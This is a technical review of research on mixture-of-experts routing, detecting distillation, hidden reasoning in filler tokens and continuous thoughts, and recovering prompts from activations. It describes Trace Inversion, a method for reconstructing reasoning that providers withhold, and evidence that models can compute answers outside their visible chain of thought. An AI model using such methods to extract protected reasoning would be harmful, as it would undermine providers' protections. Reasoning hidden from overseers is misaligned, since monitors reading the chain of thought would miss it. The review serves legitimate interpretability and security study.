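For nearly four fifths of tokens, the choice of experts hardly affected the probability of the next word. This follows partly from how confident tokens are defined, since alternative choices of experts must do well on average for a token to count as confident, but the definition doesn't determine how many tokens qualify. In three other models, 52.5% to 71.8% of tokens were confident.

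The routing had a larger effect on fragile tokens, but the words would still be a poor guide to which of the 33 sets the model had used. If an observer with full access to the model guessed the set that made the next word most likely, the guess would be right 0.8% of the time on fragile tokens, compared with 3% for a random guess. On confident tokens it would be right about half the time, but only because of tiny differences in probability that an outsider could not calculate. An observer could combine evidence from many tokens, though the model also makes a new choice for each one.

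Other evidence suggests that individual experts do affect the text in detectable ways. When Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked one expert associated with places, the probability of geographic words fell by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But blocking the experts they had linked to numbers and to connecting words had almost no effect. Their model had at most 84 million parameters and unusually simple experts, so such effects may be harder to detect in a large model. In related work, they found that five different routing designs produced models of equal quality, so good performance does not reveal which design a model uses.

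### Shadow-MoE and the inheritance of routing

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leave It to the Experts* that a student model trained on a teacher's text inherits "structural habits", including patterns of expert routing, and that these habits can be used to tell whether one model learned from another. Their method, Shadow-MoE, is meant to work even without access to the teacher's internals.

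The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and collected its replies to 280 prompts. As a proxy for the teacher, they fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, to imitate those replies, and recorded its routing on the same prompts. The students were copies of another model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The researchers trained a pair of copies for each of nine datasets of code, mathematics, science and riddles. One copy in each pair learned from the teacher and the other did not, and the test was to identify which one had.

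The method builds two profiles from the last layer of each model. The specialisation profile, S(i, d), is the share of all expert choices on prompts about subject d that go to expert i. The collaboration profile, B(i, j), records how often experts i and j process the same input. To compare the specialisation profiles of the teacher's proxy, T, and a student, U, the researchers calculate

d = min over Π of [average over subjects of W₁(Π S_T, S_U)]

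Here Π is a renumbering of the proxy's experts, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving a share from expert i to expert j contributes |i − j| times that share to the distance. A similar formula compares the collaboration profiles. The model with the lower average distance counts as the distilled one.

The distance depends on how the experts are numbered, although Li, Huang and colleagues describe it as permutation-invariant. Suppose a proxy uses three experts equally and a student uses only one. The distance is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 if the student's expert is number 1, but (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 if it is number 2. Renumbering the proxy's experts cannot remove this difference, because the proxy uses all three equally.

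With the students' real routing, the method picked the right model in eight of nine pairs. The paper reports 94%, an average over four subject groups, two of which contain a single pair. The best text-only baseline, a classifier trained to recognise each model's writing, was right in seven pairs. Random guessing would get at least eight right about 2% of the time if the pairs were independent, but they are not fully independent because they share one teacher, one proxy and one original student model.

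In a second experiment, the researchers treated the students as closed too and replaced each one with its own Moonlight proxy. The method now picked the right model in all nine pairs, and by wider margins. The specialisation distance was 11–62% lower for distilled students than for the others, compared with 4–20% in the pairs that the method got right in the first experiment.

This improvement complicates the claim of inherited routing, because the second experiment doesn't use the students' routing. The proxies learned about the students only from text. The researchers suggest that the comparison became more precise because both sides now used the same architecture. That is plausible, but it means that the method can succeed by using Moonlight's router to detect similar text.

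The proxies also had little training in which to learn new routing. With one reply per prompt and the stated batch size of 256, three passes over 280 prompts give at most six weight updates, so most of a proxy's routing must come from Moonlight's original training. The comparison left out the teacher's own routing, which chooses 8 of 256 experts, even though DeepSeek has published the teacher's weights.

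The pairs were also easier to tell apart because the student that had not learned from DeepSeek-R1 had not learned from any other teacher either. A method that recognised only the general style of reasoning models could have passed. A more convincing test would use two mixture-of-experts teachers that give nearly identical replies but have different routing, and check whether each student's routing resembled its own teacher's. Comparisons of GPT-2 with its distilled version, described in the previous section, suggest that students often reorganise what they learn.

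### From activations to upcoming routing

Predicting which experts the router will choose can make a large model run faster. The experts may not all fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the software stores some elsewhere and copies them over when the router chooses them. Each copy delays the computation. If the software can predict the next layer's experts, it can start copying them while the current layer is still running. A wrong prediction wastes time but need not change the output.

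*Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading* (2023) found a simple way to guess, which *MoE-CORE* (2026) still uses. It applies the next layer's router to the current layer's activations. This works because the router reads the residual stream, which each layer changes only by adding to it. If x is the current state, Δ is everything added before the next router, and W and b belong to that router, then, leaving aside rescaling, the next scores are

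s = W(x + Δ) + b = (Wx + b) + WΔ

The software can calculate the part in brackets immediately, so the error in its estimate is WΔ. The guess is right unless that error raises an unselected expert's score above a selected one's. For example, if the two leading experts have estimated scores of 2.0 and 1.1, the top choice changes only if Δ shifts the difference between their scores by more than 0.9.

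*HOBBIT* (2024) uses the next layer's router in this way on Mixtral-8x7B, which has only eight experts per layer, and predicts the top expert correctly in 96% of cases on average. Predicting one expert out of eight is easier than predicting every expert chosen from a much larger set. *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) looks one layer ahead in a trillion-parameter model and reports that the share of needed experts identified in advance varies substantially between layers.

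Other systems predict experts from different information. *SeqMoE* (2026) trains a network on the experts used for earlier tokens. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) describes ST-MoE, which uses tables of past expert choices. Its accuracy is mostly above 80%, and highest on mathematics. *SP-MoE* (2025) feeds the main model's routers activations from a draft model, a second model that proposes tokens for the main model to check.

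Accuracy falls when the software predicts expert choices several layers ahead, as *MoEless* (2026) reports, because more layers add to the residual stream in between. A trained predictor works better in this case than reusing the later layer's router. In *ExpertFlow* (2025), training improved accuracy by 21.79% on average when the prediction skipped layers.

By the definitions used here, a model represents its next routing choice and uses that representation, since the router reads it from the residual stream. But this follows from the router's design and doesn't mean that the model keeps a record, usable by other parts of the model, of which experts have already processed a token.

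The router appears to rely mostly on information about the text. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains routing using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many simpler components. No single concept accounted for an expert's behaviour, but combinations of features made it understandable. The design of *SP-MoE* is consistent with this. It uses the draft model's activations to choose which experts to load, and this reliably makes the system faster even though those activations cannot contain a record of choices that the main model has not yet made.

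In *Beyond the Previous Layer*, Li, Tahara and Sei (2026) found that a token's expert choices in earlier layers help predict later routing, even when the choices in the immediately preceding layer are known. They predicted the router's scores in layer 12 of OLMoE with an R² of 0.599 using only the experts chosen in layer 11, and 0.665 using those chosen in all eleven earlier layers. The gain was larger in JetMoE, where using four earlier layers instead of one raised R² from 0.209 to 0.352 at layer 12, and from 0.139 to 0.344 at layer 20. A more powerful predictor given only the preceding layer's choices was still less accurate than one given choices from several layers.

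Li, Tahara and Sei warn that this does not establish a causal memory. All the routers read the same residual stream, which contains information about the token and its context from the first layer to the last. An earlier choice of experts can therefore provide information about the text that the latest choice doesn't, even if no later layer detects which experts ran. The researchers also tried using the history of choices to select better experts, but found no reliable improvement in the model's predictions.

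### Reporting past routing

Ordinary training gives a model no feedback about which experts it used, so it has no obvious way to learn to name them. No published study appears to show a model reporting its routing without special training. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation.

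Training a model changes its weights and therefore its routing, so answers recorded in advance would soon be out of date. Geiping instead took each correct answer from the same pass through the model that produced the training signal. Geiping also gave less weight to questions that a lookup table could answer from the token and layer alone, to encourage the model to use more than the token's identity.

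The main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 22 layers. After training on this question alone, it named the top expert correctly in 70.5% of free-form answers, compared with 19.0% for the lookup table and 3.1% by chance. It scored 62.5% on the questions that the table got wrong, so it must have used the context. Other mixture-of-experts models also learned the task, with varying success.

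Models trained on a wider set of routing questions did worse on the harder ones. When asked which expert held a particular rank, such as third, the model was right 26.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the table. It hardly learned to state the top expert's share of the weight, scoring 8.4% against 5.6%.

A model could correctly report which experts processed a token without having stored a record of the choice. Attention gives later tokens partial access to the state the router used, so the model could learn to repeat the router's calculation when asked. It could also learn which experts usually handle a given kind of word in a given context, much as an outside network could.

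Near ties between experts can test this. Processing a text in a batch rather than alone can change the rounding slightly, which occasionally changes the top expert even though the text is the same. In these cases, Geiping's model could usually name one of the two candidates but was effectively guessing which of them had run. One would expect this if the model were reconstructing the choice from the text or the router's input, since a usable record of the choice would have let it do better.

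Geiping also changed the routing artificially. The models trained in free-form conversation still named the top expert more often than chance in most of these tests, but not when Geiping replaced that expert with a completely random one. This failure is harder to interpret than the failure with near ties, because an artificial change also disturbs the rest of the computation, including whatever the model uses to answer.

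It is also unclear whether the model has privileged access to its routing, meaning an advantage over another model given the same information. The lookup table is a weak baseline because it ignores context, while the full input almost completely determines the routing. A fairer comparison would be to train a second model on the same conversations and correct answers, then test whether it could name the first model's experts equally well.

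## Hidden reasoning, from answers and from activations

Anyone with a mixture-of-experts model's weights and complete input can recompute its routing. Hidden reasoning is less predictable because a model samples its reasoning tokens one at a time, so the same question can lead to different reasoning and sometimes to a different answer. A network that inferred the reasoning from the start of a reply could better predict the rest of the reply, so training on replies might reward this inference. But several lines of reasoning can lead to the same reply, so the network might infer one that never took place.

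Researchers can use an outside network to try to reconstruct reasoning that a model wrote in withheld tokens, but they need probes and interventions to find reasoning carried only in activations.

### Reconstructing withheld text

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained an inversion model to write out the reasoning that a provider withholds. They call the method Trace Inversion. Unlike someone recovering a system prompt, the attacker already knows the question and wants the text between the question and the answer.

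The attacker has no examples of the target's reasoning, so the training examples come from a surrogate, another model whose reasoning is visible. Zhang and colleagues ran the surrogate on 10,000 questions and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct summarise each reasoning trace in the style of a commercial provider. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to minimise

−log p(t | x, b, y)

where t is the surrogate's reasoning, x the question, b the summary and y the answer. Given a question, summary and answer from the target, the trained network writes the missing reasoning. A second version works without summaries.

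The researchers measured accuracy with DeepSeek-R1 as the target, because its reasoning is public. The surrogate was a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reconstructions had a token F1 of 52.8 with summaries and 49.0 without. Qwen scored only 35.4 and 37.6 when the researchers prompted it to write the reasoning without training it for the task. With R1 itself as the surrogate, the reconstructions' scores rose to 64.4 and 57.1.

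Much of the gap between training and prompting reflects length. R1's traces averaged 6,131 tokens and the prompted ones about 1,000, so the prompted traces could not cover much of R1's. On ROUGE-1, a similar measure of shared words, texts of those average lengths could score at most about 28, and the prompted traces with summaries scored 26.8. DeepSeek had also distilled the weak surrogate from R1, so its traces already resembled R1's. That advantage might not exist with another target.

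Overlap in longer runs of words was low, with BLEU scores of 16.6 with summaries and 11.5 without. The reconstructions also contain details that could not have come from the network's input. In one problem, dividing a platoon into brigades of 7 or of 12 leaves two soldiers over each time. The network wrote a trace that tests the solution on platoons of 2, 86 and 170 soldiers, although neither the summary nor the answer mentions such tests. The tests are sensible, but the target may not have made them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that for closed models nobody can tell whether a reconstruction matches the real reasoning.

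They mainly wanted to know whether the traces are useful for training. They fine-tuned two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on different records of R1's work and tested them on mathematics (MATH500) and on physics, chemistry and mathematics together (JEEBench). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its reconstructions come from the inversion model trained on the weak surrogate.

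| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Weak surrogate's reasoning | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Reconstructions without summaries | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
| Reconstructions with summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
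| R1's real reasoning | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Reconstructions with summaries were better training data than anything else available to an attacker, but training on them did not improve every score. Qwen's score on MATH500 stayed the same, and Llama got worse at coding.

When the inversion model had trained on R1's traces, students sometimes learned more from its reconstructions than from the real reasoning. Without summaries, Llama scored 62.0% on MATH500 after training on the reconstructions and 59.6% after training on the real traces. Zhang and colleagues explain that real reasoning contains dead ends and changes of direction, whereas an inversion model that already knows the answer writes a cleaner path to it. If so, the reconstructions were more useful partly because they were less accurate, so a student's improvement is poor evidence that the reconstructed reasoning matches what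 the target wrote.

### Matching a particular model's reasoning

A reconstruction might be generic reasoning that any model could have written for that question. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reply contains clues to the reasoning of the particular model that wrote it.

They trained one reconstruction model on replies from four families: DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen. For each reply, they paired the real reasoning with imitations that other models had written to fit the same question and reply. Let

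s(z) = log [R(z | x, y) / R₀(z | x, y)]

where z is a piece of reasoning, R is the model in training and R₀ is the same model before training. The training minimises

−log σ(β [s(real) − s(imitation)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the real reasoning relative to the imitation.

For each test problem, the model wrote two reconstructions, one from the target's reply and one from another family's reply with the same final answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged which was closer to the target's real reasoning. It preferred the reconstruction from the target's own reply in 57–65% of comparisons, counting a tie as half. For MiMo, a family not in the training data, the figure was 60.5%. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave lower figures, 55–58%, and the two judges agreed on about 70% of comparisons.

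Replies therefore carry some information about how the model reasoned, or at least about how it writes. The judges considered phrasing and notation as well as solution strategy, so a reconstruction could win by copying the style of the visible reply. Shen and colleagues say their experiment does not isolate the clues or show that the reconstructions recover the model's actual reasoning process.

Here too, usefulness did not track accuracy. In 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science, a small student model learned more from the reconstructions than from the real reasoning. Shen and colleagues also trained a version of Trace Inversion on R1's traces and applied it to replies from newer models. After training on that version's reconstructions of DeepSeek's reasoning, the student scored 28.5% on simple word problems, hardly more than the 27.2% it had scored before training. It scored 57.9%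 when trained on reconstructions from Shen and colleagues' method.

### How much harder it is to learn from answers alone

The inversion models learned from examples of real reasoning, but an ordinary student model trained on published replies may have only questions and answers. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) works out how much difference the missing reasoning makes.

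Their reasoner is a fixed rule f that reads a string of tokens and produces the next one. Starting from a question, the reasoner applies f, appends the result and repeats this T times. The last token is the answer and the others are the reasoning. The learner is given a class F of possible rules that includes f, but not f itself. It is trained on either questions with their answers or the full strings, and in both cases it is tested on predicting the answers to new questions.

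Suppose F is finite. To be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new questions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs no more than

(2/ε) [log |F| + log (1/δ)]

examples, where |F| is the number of rules. If 1,000 bits are enough to specify a rule and ε and δ are both 0.01, this comes to about 140,000 examples. The bound is the same whether the learner sees the reasoning or not, and however long the reasoning is, because there is still only one rule to find.

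With infinite classes, seeing the reasoning can greatly reduce the data needed. Learning theory often measures the size of a class by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs to which its rules can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For some classes, learning from answers alone takes a number of examples proportional to T × d. Joshi and colleagues showed that about d × log T examples are enough when the reasoning is visible. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) then proved that the number needed with visible reasoning does not have to depend on T. It also proved that with answers alone, the number can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class.

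An example adapted from their proof shows where the difference comes from. Each rule has its own secret sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the start of the sequence, the rule produces the next secret bit, and otherwise it produces 0. Suppose T is 3 and the secret sequence begins 000101.

| Question | Tokens produced | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

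The three answers are the fourth, fifth and sixth secret bits, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. A learner that sees only answers must therefore see all three questions. But the tokens produced for the last question contain all three answers.

A learner with enough data may still be unable to find the rule in a reasonable time. When the reasoning is visible, each string provides T examples of a text followed by its next token, which is how language models normally train. If the rule for one token is easy to learn from such examples, so is the whole process. When only the answers are visible, the learner has to find a rule that gives the right answer after T repetitions, without seeing the tokens in between.

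Joshi and colleagues prove that this can be infeasible even for a very simple kind of rule:

next bit = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here x₁ to x_d are the last d bits of the string, and w₁ to w_d and b are fixed numbers. The number of examples needed to learn such a rule to a given accuracy from answers alone grows no faster than d², however long the reasoning is. But no algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone in time polynomial in d, T and the length of the question, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption would follow from the security of RSA encryption. When the reasoning is visible, a standard method learns the same rules efficiently.

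Two later papers extend the theory of visible reasoning. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) covers reasoners that sample their tokens, as language models do, and shows that a learner can approximate the probabilities of whole reasoning traces. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which one wrong token anywhere in the reasoning counts as a failure.

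### Whether a student builds a copy of the reasoner

The theory offers little support for a strong reading of the conjecture about infrastructure, on which a student trained only on a reasoning model's answers would contain a copy of the hidden reasoner. Its guarantees for learning from answers cover only the answers, and different reasoners can give the same ones. For example, to add up the time someone spent on three crosswords and eight sudokus, one reasoner could start with the crosswords and another with the sudokus. A student could not work out which one to copy from any number of answers. Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner can acquire the entire reasoning process, but only if the reasoning is in its training data.

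The result about computation is a further obstacle, since a student may not find any rule that predicts the answers, let alone the original one. But this is a worst-case result, and real reasoning may have regularities that make it easier to learn. The theory also makes the student's task easier in one way, by letting the learner's rule run for T steps. A student that has to answer immediately could not step through 6,000 tokens of reasoning in a few dozen layers, so it would need a shorter method.

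In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning on 10,000 of R1's answers made Qwen worse on both tests and improved Llama by at most two points. Answers from GPT-5.4 mini lowered Llama's score on MATH500 from 42.1% to 13.0%. Training on short answers may have discouraged the students from writing out their own reasoning. The results show no sign that the students inherited their teachers' reasoning, though 10,000 examples is a small number and a student might learn more from a much larger collection.

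The conjecture is more plausible in a weaker form, where the student learns only partial rules about how hidden reasoning affects replies. Experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that such rules exist and that a network can learn them, though their network learned from real reasoning.

### Filler tokens

Even a perfect reconstruction of withheld text would recover only what the model wrote, and some of the computation behind an answer may not appear in any text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) studied this with filler tokens, a sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 100 placed between the question and the answer. The sequence was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. But the model runs all its layers at every filler position, and it can use the results through attention when it answers.

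Studies from 2024 had found that meaningless filler tokens helped only models trained with them. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 recent models that had no such training. Each prompt included ten solved examples, and the model had to answer immediately. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six models without filler and with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
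|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but this result may have been biased because its interface does not let users insert text into a reply. The best filler varied between models and tasks. For example, counting as filler did not help Qwen3-235B, but a list of animals helped it count the variables in a piece of code.

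Baherwani and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct answer to the variable-counting task from Qwen's activations, averaged over the filler positions. From the 15th of Qwen's 94 layers onwards, the probes predicted the answer better when the filler was animal names than when it was Fibonacci numbers, which help the model less, or when there was no filler. Information about the answer therefore builds up in activations at positions where the text is irrelevant to the answer.

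They also copied activations from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Patching at layers 0 to 30 closed more than 90% of the accuracy gap between the two runs, whereas patching at layer 70 or later made the model worse. This is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than it seems, because a patch in the earliest layers does little more than replace one set of filler words with the other. It should therefore work whether or not the activations contain any reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues similarly caution that early activations may steer later computation without containing the useful intermediate results.

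Filler can also help without hidden reasoning. In another test, on multiplication problems without solved examples, filler still helped Qwen when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. The model could not have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler may have helped by changing how attention was distributed or where the answer came in the sequence.

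In another experiment, the system prompt told the model to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers met a hidden condition. When the condition was an odd product, filler raised Opus 4.5's success from 33.5% to 44.5% without making its other answers less accurate. The model could check this condition without computing the product, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd. Filler made no significant difference for conditions based on division by 3 and 7, which were harder to check.

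### Continuous thought

Filler gives a model more positions to compute in, but the input at those positions is always the same. In continuous thought, the model produces the inputs itself, as vectors. Instead of picking a token and looking up its vector, the model uses its final state directly as the next input:

u_{t+1} = h_t

where h_t is the last layer's output at position t and u_{t+1} is the input at the next position. After a fixed number of such steps, often six, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer. Picking a token discards most of what the state contains, so a continuous thought could in principle carry more information than a written word.

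Most studies examine two methods of training such models. Coconut begins with a model that writes out its reasoning and gradually replaces all the written steps with vectors. CODI trains a model to reason in vectors and in words at the same time, and aligns the activations from both kinds of reasoning at a key token.

Coconut had done well on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about chains of categories. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) replicated this with a small GPT-2 model, which got 98.0% right when trained with Coconut, 76.0% when trained to answer immediately, and 74.2% when trained to write out its reasoning. Earlier work had suggested that Coconut's vectors let the model explore several chains at once.

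Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the continuous thought early to see when the answer settled. On ProsQA and a similar set of puzzles, models usually reached their final answer without any of their six vectors. The researchers then trained models on identical data to answer in all three ways. On the puzzles, answering immediately was as accurate as using Coconut's vectors and within 0.4 percentage points of using CODI's. The vectors' apparent advantage had probably come from differences in training, since only some of the models had seen worked solutions.

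On arithmetic word problems, stopping early did change the answers, so the models were using their vectors, but the vectors helped little. Four models were trained to answer immediately, with continuous thought, and with written reasoning. With continuous thought, two did slightly worse than when answering immediately, one did 0.9 points better, and one did 5.9 points better. All four did better still when they wrote out their reasoning, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

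### Reading continuous thoughts

Because the vectors come from the last layer, a researcher can multiply them by the model's output matrix and see which tokens they are closest to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this for the problem with the crosswords and sudokus. At ten minutes per crossword and five per sudoku, the solution is

10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70

and the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order as the top tokens of different vectors. The researchers wrote a program that searches for such sequences, in which the numbers that go into each step must appear before its result. Among correctly answered problems, it found a complete known solution in 65–93% of cases, depending on the model and method. It found fewer when the answer was wrong.

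The search accepts any of the ten closest tokens at each position and usually looks for several correct solutions, so some matches could arise by chance. A second method guards against this and can be used without knowing the solution. It proposes a step that a vector might encode, changes the question, and checks whether the decoded tokens change as they should if the vector encodes that step. With this method, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only for a minority of wrong ones.

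*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared continuous thoughts with the activations of a model writing out the same reasoning. A linear map from one to the other raised their cosine similarity by 0.61 over leaving them unchanged. Decoding the continuous thoughts directly into words gave the correct top token 38% of the time. Much of the content of written reasoning can therefore be recovered from continuous thoughts, though often not its exact words.

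### Whether models use their continuous thoughts

A calculation can be readable in the vectors even if the answer does not depend on it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped reasoning between unrelated questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, both for models that wrote out their reasoning and for versions trained with Coconut. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap and the share of answers that changed, all in per cent.

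| Model | Written reasoning, accuracy | Written reasoning, changed | Coconut, accuracy | Coconut, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 |

Replacing the written reasoning with reasoning about another question greatly reduced performance, but replacing the vectors had almost no effect. The models had learned to use Coconut on the kind of logic puzzles for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the vectors unnecessary, and MMLU depends heavily on knowledge. The experiment therefore does not show that continuous thought never contributes to the answer.

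The vectors do have some effect on arithmetic, which requires more steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), setting one of six vectors to zero changed about 10–20% of answers to arithmetic word problems in several of the models tested, and more in some. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed less than 10% of answers. Stronger models were less sensitive.

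Li and colleagues also traced how a change in one step affected later ones. Each step mainly influenced the next in written reasoning, but in continuous thought the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it tended to run from the early vectors straight to the last. A list of decoded numbers can therefore look like a calculation done in that order even when the model combines the vectors in some other way.

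Chang and colleagues' figures suggest that the early vectors play a modest role in the outcome, although they describe the vectors as critical. Removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of answers. Inserting another problem's vectors changed 2.5%, whereas inserting its written reasoning changed 95.0%. Small deliberate edits changed up to 24.1%. The most effective edit moved a vector in whichever direction made the correct answer more likely. The vectors can therefore influence the answer, but such a direction could exist even if the model did not normally store its reasoning in them.

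Models that reason about images give similar results. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that replacing the vectors with noise, or with one vector shared by every image and position, hardly affected performance. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four such models and found that each was about as accurate with at least one type of uninformative replacement.

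Training may explain why the vectors often contain so little. Once Coconut has replaced all the written steps, only the answer guides the training, which doesn't specify what each vector should hold. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that training could collapse with more vectors. With five, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 12.5%. The vectors in the failed model had become nearly identical, and they decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no information about whether to add or subtract.

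Wei and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a second network during training, which had to write out step k of the known solution from the k-th vector alone. This adds the loss

−Σₖ log p(sₖ | zₖ)

where sₖ is the written step and zₖ is the vector. In GPT-2, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% of a model that wrote out its reasoning. The second network isn't needed once training is over, but it can still translate each vector into words. These vectors are readable because the researchers trained them to be, using written solutions. A student that trained only on a reasoning model's answers would have no such solutions to guide it.

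## Memory held in cached activations

Reasoning in continuous thoughts takes special training, but every transformer passes vectors forward through its KV cache. The model can access earlier words only through these vectors.

In normal use, the cache contains no information beyond what the text and the weights determine, because processing the whole text again would produce exactly the same keys and values. Pakniyat proves this in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026).

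The words and the weights determine everything in the cache, but it can still hold the results of calculations that a reader could not easily repeat. For example, it may reflect which word the model rated most likely just before the software picked a different one. A model that used these results would be using more than the words alone.

### Why different prompts leave different states

A transformer mixes many tokens into each vector, which might seem bound to lose information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that it almost never does. Let r(s; θ) be the vector that a model with weights θ computes at the last position of prompt s, after the final layer. With probability one,

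if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call such a function injective. The probability refers to the random choice of the initial weights, which must come from a continuous distribution such as a bell curve. The result still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The network's components must also be analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy.

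The proof looks at the squared distance between two prompts' states,

f(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is an analytic function of the weights. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it. If a model had a single weight and two prompts led to the states θ² and 2θ, for instance, the states would coincide only when θ was exactly 0 or 2. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. When the prompts differ before the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues do this by making an attention head copy the first token that differs. Training does not undo the separation, because a gradient step cannot squeeze a whole region of possible weights onto the thin set.

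There are exceptions. A model built with identical embeddings for two tokens cannot distinguish them. The theorem also assumes unlimited precision, whereas computers round their numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than vectors, and some prompts must share a vector.

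Anyone seems unlikely to come across such a pair by accident. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources and compared the last states of all 5 billion pairs. No two states were closer than their threshold of 0.000001 in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each, and found no match among more than 343 billion pairs.

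Rounding the weights to four bits produced no matches either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found none in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to eight bits. But the most similar pairs became harder to tell apart as prompts got longer and rounding got coarser.

### Rebuilding a prompt one token at a time

The theorem guarantees that the last state identifies the prompt, but it does not provide a way to find that prompt. SIPIT, an algorithm from the same paper, does this, but it needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer, not just the last state.

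1. Start with an empty text.
2. Add a candidate token to the text recovered so far, run the model, and compute the state at the new position.
3. If this state matches the observed one within a small tolerance, keep the token. If not, try another.
4. Move to the next position and repeat until the observed states run out.

The method works because each state depends only on its own token and the earlier tokens, which the algorithm has already recovered. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T × V trials. It also tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. If three candidates give states of 1.2, 2.0 and 2.9 on a single dimension, the smallest gap is 0.8, so an error of less than 0.4 in the observed state cannot change which candidate is nearest.

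SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in about 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. With Llama 3.1 8B, with weights rounded to four bits, SIPIT again recovered every token of ten-token prompts. It tried roughly 270 tokens at each position, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

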